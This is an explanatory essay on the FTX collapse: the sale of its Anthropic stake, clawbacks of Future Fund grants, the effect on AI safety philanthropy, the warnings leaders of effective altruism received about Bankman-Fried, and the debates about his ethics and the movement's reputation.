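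He is right that the sale gave up an enormous gain. But the $500 million came from FTX's customers, who had not agreed to invest in an AI company and wanted their deposits back. When FTX failed, it was about $8 billion short. The Anthropic shares could not have filled that gap in 2022, and even at the 2024 price they would have covered only about a sixth of it. To collect the later gain, the estate would have had to hold a risky private investment for years while customers waited for their money.

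The case for holding on also looks better when one picks only the assets that rose. The estate sold its stake in the software company Anysphere for the $200,000 that FTX had paid, and SpaceX later reportedly agreed to a deal valuing Anysphere at $60 billion. The estate also sold tens of millions of tokens of the cryptocurrency Solana at around $64 each. Solana reached $293 in January 2025 but was back below $70 by the day after Anthropic's listing. Administrators in 2024 could not have known which of these assets would perform like Anthropic.

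The result is still partly unfair, because FTX's customers unknowingly took the risk and Abu Dhabi, Jane Street and the other buyers got most of the reward. If the estate had let creditors choose between cash and shares, some would now be much richer, although a court would have had to work out how to divide non-voting stock in a private company among a very large number of people. None of this gives Bankman-Fried a claim to the money, since any gain would have gone to the people FTX owed.

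Bankman-Fried's lawyers wanted to use the Anthropic investment as evidence of good business judgement at his 2023 trial. Prosecutors asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to exclude evidence of Anthropic's valuation, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (roughly, "the most regrettable investment in history", 2026). Kaplan excluded it. Someone who takes customers' deposits by deception has committed fraud whether the investment then fails or succeeds. At the sentencing in March 2024, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying it back.

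### The unpaid grants

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental questions about whether the businesses behind the fund were legitimate, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

People with approved but unpaid grants might already have left a job or hired an assistant. Their best legal hope was to file a claim as creditors of FTX, behind or alongside customers who had lost their savings, and a promised gift is a weak claim compared with theirs. Others had received a first instalment and were halfway through a project. Grantees who had received their full grants were better off for the moment, but they didn't know whether they could safely spend the money. Several grantees told the *Times* anonymously that they feared having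 to return it.

Other funders improvised emergency help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered a faster process for urgent requests. Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects, offered bridging grants of less than $10,000 to people who had been counting on the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for funding. These offers suited people who needed a few months' salary, but nobody proposed to take over all of the Future Fund's commitments.

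### How clawback works

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's recovery of money that the company paid out before it failed. It is meant to stop some people from gaining at the expense of everyone else the company owed. American law allows several kinds of clawback, which reach back over different periods.

If an insolvent company repays a creditor in the 90 days before it files for bankruptcy, the estate can often recover the payment as a "preference", because that creditor was paid ahead of the others. The period is a year for company insiders. For FTX, the 90 days began in mid-August 2022.

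A grant usually isn't the repayment of a debt, so the law on fraudulent transfers matters more to charities. The federal Bankruptcy Code covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and estates can also use state laws that commonly allow four. The estate can win by showing that the company made the payment to cheat its creditors. It can also win without proving bad intent if the company was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value.

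A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that it gave the company value in return. A supplier who sold FTX $10,000 of computers at a fair price is mostly safe. Anthropic had issued shares for its $500 million, and the estate sold those shares rather than trying to reverse the payment. A charity that accepted $10,000 for AI safety research may have acted just as honestly and done excellent work, but it gave FTX nothing that creditors could use. Federal law exempts some ordinary charitable donations from these rules, but only those made by individuals, and much of the FTX money came from companies.

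Spending the money doesn't end the liability. A charity that has already paid its researchers may have to raise the same sum from other donors to repay the grant.

The Future Fund existed entirely within the two-year clawback period. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a widely used survey on LessWrong, leaves out the fund's grants from August 2022 onwards because many recipients had to return them. That is a cautious way of counting, but earlier grants were not legally safe either. Small grantees were protected in practice because suing a student over $5,000 costs more than it could bring in. An estate generally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so for much of that time larger recipients had to decide whether to spend the money, set it aside or negotiate.

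### Who paid the money back

Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, made the largest repayment in the movement. In December 2023 it announced a settlement of about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Bankruptcy estates often accept less than the full amount to avoid a lawsuit, so the full repayment suggests that the charities had a weak legal position, did not want to keep the money, or both.

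Soon after the collapse, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, announced that it would return its $1.25 million grant without waiting for a demand. It said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. Returning a grant is easier for a charity that has other donors and hasn't yet spent the money.

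Other recipients ended up in dispute with the estate. In October 2023 the administrators asked the bankruptcy court to let them demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. They said it had received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022 and had declined to account for the money voluntarily. In 2024 the administrators sued Lightcone Infrastructure to recover close to $5 million. While such a dispute lasts, a small charity has to pay lawyers and hold back cash, and other donors may hesitate to give money that could end up with FTX's creditors.

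### The effect on AI safety funding

The *Overview* estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. It also estimates how much funding remained from the other main philanthropic funders over the next two years.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46M | $63.6M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30M | $13.2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3M | $4M |
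| These funders together | about $80M | about $81M |

In about half a year, the Future Fund gave 40% as much as these funders gave in all of 2023. At that pace, it would have given more than $60 million in a full year. It was probably on course to become the largest or second-largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

Funding fell, but not to an unusually low level. The *Overview* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since 2017 at about $336 million, or between $40 million and $50 million a year, so its 2023 figure was ordinary. The collapse removed an extra source of money that had existed for less than a year. This was serious for those who had planned around it, but for the field as a whole it looks more like the loss of a year or two of growth.

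These numbers are rough because they depend on which grants count as AI safety and because the funders sometimes give to each other. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The *Overview* estimates this spending at about $32 million a year for four companies, with a range from $19 million to $54 million, and describes the estimate as conservative.

The loss of expected money was far larger, potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year across longtermist organisations. Judging by the fund's first months, AI safety would have received a minority of this. Most of the money was never really available, because it consisted of the paper value of FTX and its tokens, which rested on a business that had spent its customers' deposits. Its disappearance changed plans and careers, but it was not an accounting loss to AI safety in the way that an unpaid grant or the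 Effective Ventures settlement was a loss to the people involved.

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments and said it would have to raise its bar for grants, since more applicants would now be competing for its money. The pause was also due to a fall in Meta's share price of almost two-thirds that year, because Open Philanthropy's main donor, Moskovitz, held much of his wealth in Meta. So it is difficult to say how many applicants rejected in 2023 would have received funding if FTX had survived or had never existed.

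Smaller funders noticed the change most. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many of the small grants that let people try AI safety research, estimated that it was short by about $450,000 a month, enough for about 18 grants at its median AI safety grant size of about $25,000. Applicants could run out of money even though the movement as a whole appeared rich, because most of its remaining money belonged to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's AI safety teams had too few staff to assess many more grants.

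The *Overview* gives a higher total for 2024, $111.2 million, but the three funders in the table account for almost none of the growth. The other $30 million came largely from newer sources, including a US National Science Foundation programme, a one-off set of grants from OpenAI and a fund set up by several AI companies. AI companies and governments were starting to pay for outside research that had depended mostly on a few wealthy donors. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research with about $40 million to spend, more than the Future Fund's entire AI safety giving up to August 2022. By then the field had probably replaced the money FTX had provided, though not the sums people had once expected from it.

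Anthropic's listing may add much more. Tallinn led the company's first funding round in May 2021 and Moskovitz took part, according to Huxiu. They are also the main donors behind the two largest funders in the table. To the extent that they or their foundations kept their shares, the rise in Anthropic's value that FTX's creditors missed has increased what the remaining funders can give and tied more of the field's money to an AI company's share price.

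## Warnings, investigations and the damage to reputation

Leaders of effective altruism heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty more than four years before FTX failed. No published evidence shows that any of them knew he was taking customers' money.

### The 2018 walkout at Alameda

In early April 2018, four Alameda executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and said they would quit if he refused. He sat in silence, walked out, and turned them down the next day. The management team then left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

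TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) reconstructed the dispute from interviews and a document the executives had prepared for the confrontation. The executives accused him of gross negligence, of "misreporting numbers" and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told the magazine that staff didn't know how much money the firm had. Early executives believed he had broken an agreement to keep only 40% of the company, and two people said he had registered himself as its sole owner. Three former employees said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

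Some of these complaints were about bad management and others were about dishonesty. The two overlap, since a firm that misreports its numbers to investors may be committing fraud. But FTX did not exist until 2019, and none of the people who complained said they had warned of specific crimes or foreseen anything on the scale of what followed.

Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Alameda after running the Centre for Effective Altruism, took her concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, according to four people who knew of the conversations. Bankman-Fried was then on the Centre's board. One senior figure wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reports that the trustees discussed the allegations but took no action. Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019.

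MacAskill and Beckstead went on to work on the Future Fund. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

*The New Yorker* later reported that in July 2022, closer to the collapse, someone warned a private Slack group of the movement's leaders that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried and that his reputation might get much worse. A member of the group said few people responded. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the message.

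### MacAskill's account and his critics

MacAskill said little in public until April 2024, on the advice of his lawyers and at the request of the law firm investigating a charity whose board he had sat on. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), he wrote that he had heard about the Alameda dispute only after it was over. Those who left had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return, and had expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX became hugely successful, MacAskill concluded that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

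MacAskill thought the people who had left Alameda had reached the same conclusion. The investor most closely involved in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda. By 2022, former critics were trading on FTX, advising the Future Fund or accepting its grants. One later wrote that he had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried because his predictions of disaster had turned out so wrong. Several people who had left or reduced their investment checked MacAskill's account and told him it was accurate.

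MacAskill told Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024) that the oddest sign to him had been FTX's attempt to raise money in Saudi Arabia, which he learned about in September 2022. He asked Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh, who later pleaded guilty to fraud, said no.

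This account conflicts with the magazine's in two places. The magazine's sources said that the warnings to MacAskill and the others began in the weeks before the walkout and covered lying and relationships with subordinates as well as competence. Bouscal also recalled that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in late 2018. MacAskill told Greenberg that he remembered the argument being about something else, and that he had contacted the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate them.

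Readers of *Personal reflections on FTX* questioned how much the later friendliness of former critics proved. One pointed out that staying close to FTX kept people close to its money, while keeping away hurt them professionally. Another had estimated in November 2021 that FTX customers had a 10% chance per year of losing their funds, and had passed on worries about reckless spending. He was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud, and he halved the estimate in March 2022. He said that several people had each had some of the relevant information, but nobody had put it together.

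MacAskill's evidence is a good explanation of why he did not suspect fraud, which professional investors with more to lose also missed. It is a weaker defence of his vouching for Bankman-Fried, because commercial success could disprove the prediction that Alameda would fail but not the complaint that its founder had lied.

MacAskill has since put more of the blame on a lack of oversight. In November 2025 he told the political theorist Yascha Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, that introducing Bankman-Fried to the movement was "a matter of great shame". He thought a run of successful bets had corrupted an already arrogant man, and that nobody should rely on a powerful person's good character when there are no checks on their power.

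### What the inquiries examined

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz soon after the collapse to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced their main finding, that no evidence showed anyone at the charity had known of the criminal fraud. Jason Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the work, confirmed this and added that it matched testimony at the trial, where three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues said that only they and he had known.

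The charity did not publish the report, saying that this could waive legal privilege and expose people who had spoken in confidence. It acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern, but the published finding covers only that. Readers therefore can't tell what the lawyers learned about the 2018 warnings. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the charity's board over its handling of FTX, called for an external investigation with public results.

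The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British half of Effective Ventures in December 2022. It examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they had managed conflicts of interest. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) was favourable about the trustees' response to the bankruptcy. They had quickly set aside the FTX money and excluded the two trustees with conflicts of interest from decisions about it. The inquiry was more critical of the years before. Until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts, nobody received formal training in recognising them, and it was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation.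 The charity had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The regulator found no evidence that either trustee had acted against the charity's interests, and both resigned during the inquiry.

These findings make a conspiracy very unlikely, but they don't settle whether the movement's leaders were careless about a donor's character, as most of their critics inside the movement alleged.

### The evidence that his ethics caused the fraud

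The strongest evidence comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had dated Bankman-Fried and pleaded guilty. Testifying for the prosecution in October 2023, she said he called himself a utilitarian and believed that the usual utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work. She said the only rule that mattered to him was to do whatever maximised utility. InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’* gives the fullest wording of this testimony.

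Ellison also said that Bankman-Fried's view made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time" (Katersky, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*). She was a cooperating witness hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to present herself as someone he had led astray. But she knew his thinking better than almost anyone, and her account fits what he had told Cowen about gambling with the Earth.

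At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, Judge Kaplan recalled Ellison's testimony about a similar coin toss with the world at stake, and saw the same appetite for risk in the crime. Kaplan said Bankman-Fried knew his actions were criminal and regretted only "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

A selfish man could have made that bet too. Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried gave himself a 5% chance of becoming US president (Fortune, 2023). He could have taken many of the same gambles out of either ambition or altruism, so it is hard to tell from his conduct which motivated him.

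### Whether he meant it

Within days of the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried seemed to admit that his talk of ethics had been largely insincere. When Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked him in Twitter messages whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, he answered "Yeah". Futurism quotes him as adding "I mean that's not *all* of it", but "it's a lot".

Many people took this as a confession that he had never believed in effective altruism. But Piper had just reminded him of an earlier interview in which he rejected doing unethical things for the greater good, and he may have been disowning only that rejection. On that reading, he was sincere about altruism but only pretended to respect moral limits, which would support Ellison's account rather than undermine it.

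Two weeks later he gave his own explanation in Axios' *Sam Bankman-Fried on what was real, what was "corporate bullshit"* (2022), saying "The thing that was bullshit was not EA." He said that he cared deeply about effective altruism, and that he had been putting on a show with things like FTX's collection of regulatory licences, some of which were not "ultimately meaningful". By then he was expecting criminal charges. The crypto critic Molly White argued in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that he was giving such interviews purely to stay out of prison, so neither version deserves much trust.

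Bankman-Fried's actions before he was rich are better evidence of whether he was sincere. He argued about utilitarianism online as a student, when nobody could gain much by it, and he donated a large share of his pay at Jane Street. MacAskill told Greenberg that if Bankman-Fried had been faking, it was "the most wild long con ever". This doesn't prove he was still sincere at 30, though, and MacAskill accepted that power might have changed Bankman-Fried's motives without his noticing.

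Michael Lewis, who spent months with Bankman-Fried before and after the collapse, also portrays him as sincere. Lewis's book *Going Infinite* came out on 3 October 2023, the day the trial began. In Lewis's account, Bankman-Fried reasons his way to caring about humanity but feels very little for the people around him. Lewis quotes private notes in which Bankman-Fried writes that he feels no pleasure, love, pride or devotion. FTX's chief operating officer, who spent weeks after the collapse trying to understand it, told Lewis that Bankman-Fried had "absolutely zero empathy".

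Reviewers mostly objected that Lewis had believed too much of what Bankman-Fried told him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Lewis's own anecdotes show a habitual liar, and that Lewis declined to draw that conclusion. Critics also attacked his remark, while promoting the book, that FTX had been a "great real business". Current Affairs' *The Rise and Fall of Crypto Lunacy* (2023) put that claim to Zeke Faux, a reporter who had written his own book on crypto. FTX did earn large trading fees, but customers used it because they believed it was holding their deposits, so the honest business can't easily be separated from the dishonest one.

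### The debate on naive consequentialism

If Bankman-Fried was sincere, the movement had to ask whether its ideas had encouraged him. Naive consequentialism means acting on one's own estimate of the consequences, even when this means breaking ordinary rules such as honesty. Critics argue that any movement devoted to doing the *most* good encourages this thinking, because its members will see any rule as an obstacle whenever they calculate that breaking it would do more good.

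Karnofsky, himself part of the movement, gave one of the clearest statements of this worry before the collapse, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (September 2022). He argued that people who maximise one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which is dangerous when they are unsure what is worth maximising. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided the danger because they were too sensible to follow the idea all the way.

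A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* wrote that effective altruists are about one millionth of the world's population, yet had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history. That percentage rests on a single case, which isn't enough to estimate a rate. People with no interest in moral philosophy also ran huge cryptocurrency frauds in the same years.

Defenders reply that the movement's writers had warned against doing this. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the bankruptcy, warns that history is "littered with people doing bad things while believing they were doing good". Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have advised following firm moral rules, because people who calculate case by case make mistakes and favour themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this argument in a well-known essay on why ends don't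 justify means among humans. When someone shared the essay on Facebook years before FTX, Bankman-Fried commented that the point was obvious.

MacAskill also doubts that anyone weighed the costs and benefits of the fraud. He had half expected the trial to turn up a spreadsheet doing so, but it did not. The fraud was disastrous by utilitarian standards, and research on white-collar crime suggests that offenders rarely reason carefully about what they are doing. He told the podcaster Sam Harris much the same in Making Sense's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, where he put most of the blame on hubris. But he conceded to Greenberg that he worried about indirect influences, since a man who thinks he is saving the world may feel entitled to break a few rules, or may stop paying attention to what happens if he loses.

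The defenders are right about the texts, and the indirect routes are more plausible than a deliberate calculation. But the prohibition in the texts was weak. They mostly recommended honesty because it leads to better results in the long run, and that reason is unlikely to restrain someone confident that he can predict the results himself. By Ellison's account, Bankman-Fried had considered this argument and rejected it. A person who thinks stealing is wrong whatever it achieves can't justify it by predicting good results, though many people with that belief steal anyway.

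### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the movement's goals as well as its methods. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that these movements share members, wealthy funders and a vision of a technological utopia. They trace this vision to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build AGI.

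Gebru and Torres argue that people who warn that AGI could destroy humanity and people who want to build it as fast as possible belong to the same project. In their view, both groups treat AGI as the decisive event in history, and both draw money and attention away from people whom AI harms now, such as underpaid data workers and the targets of biased systems. They would rather have engineers build narrow systems whose purpose is clear enough to test. They saw Bankman-Fried's patronage as typical because a few rich men were deciding which futures deserved funding.

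The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to earlier versions of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They wrote that people who use the acronym lump together groups with different histories and politics, including a left-wing tradition of thinking about technology, and infer a common purpose from shared acquaintances. That is a fair objection to the genealogy, because an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. But it doesn't answer the complaint about concentrated funding, since FTX, Moskovitz and Tallinn did supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2022.

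### Surveys and politics

MacAskill recalled thinking after the collapse that effective altruism had perhaps a 20% chance of never recovering. The surveys suggest that the collapse seriously damaged trust among the movement's members but had much less effect on everyone else.

In December 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed members of the movement. About half said the crisis had made them concerned about its central organisations, leaders or norms, and more than 30% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leadership. Average satisfaction with the community fell modestly but remained positive. People who had already left in disgust were unlikely to answer, so the actual loss of trust was probably somewhat larger.

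Effective altruism had little reputation to lose among the general public. Earlier in 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 American adults and estimated that only 2.6% knew what it was. Many people who learned of it later must have done so through news of the fraud.

Concern about AI itself grew in the following year. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, when it surveyed 11,201 adults. ChatGPT probably explains most of the change. The scandal evidently did not stop the public from worrying about AI, though these surveys do not measure trust in AI safety organisations.

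The damage is easier to see in politics, where opponents of AI regulation use "effective altruist" as an accusation. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of cloaking itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism. Both men were in open dispute with the company, and neither offered evidence that its safety concerns were insincere. Bankman-Fried's early investment of $500 million in Anthropic makes such attacks easier, but it has no bearing on whether a proposed law or a limit on weapons is sensible.

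Anthropic has distanced itself from the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei, its president, told *Wired* in March 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum accused the company of not being candid about its ties to the movement. Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic's staff a few months earlier.
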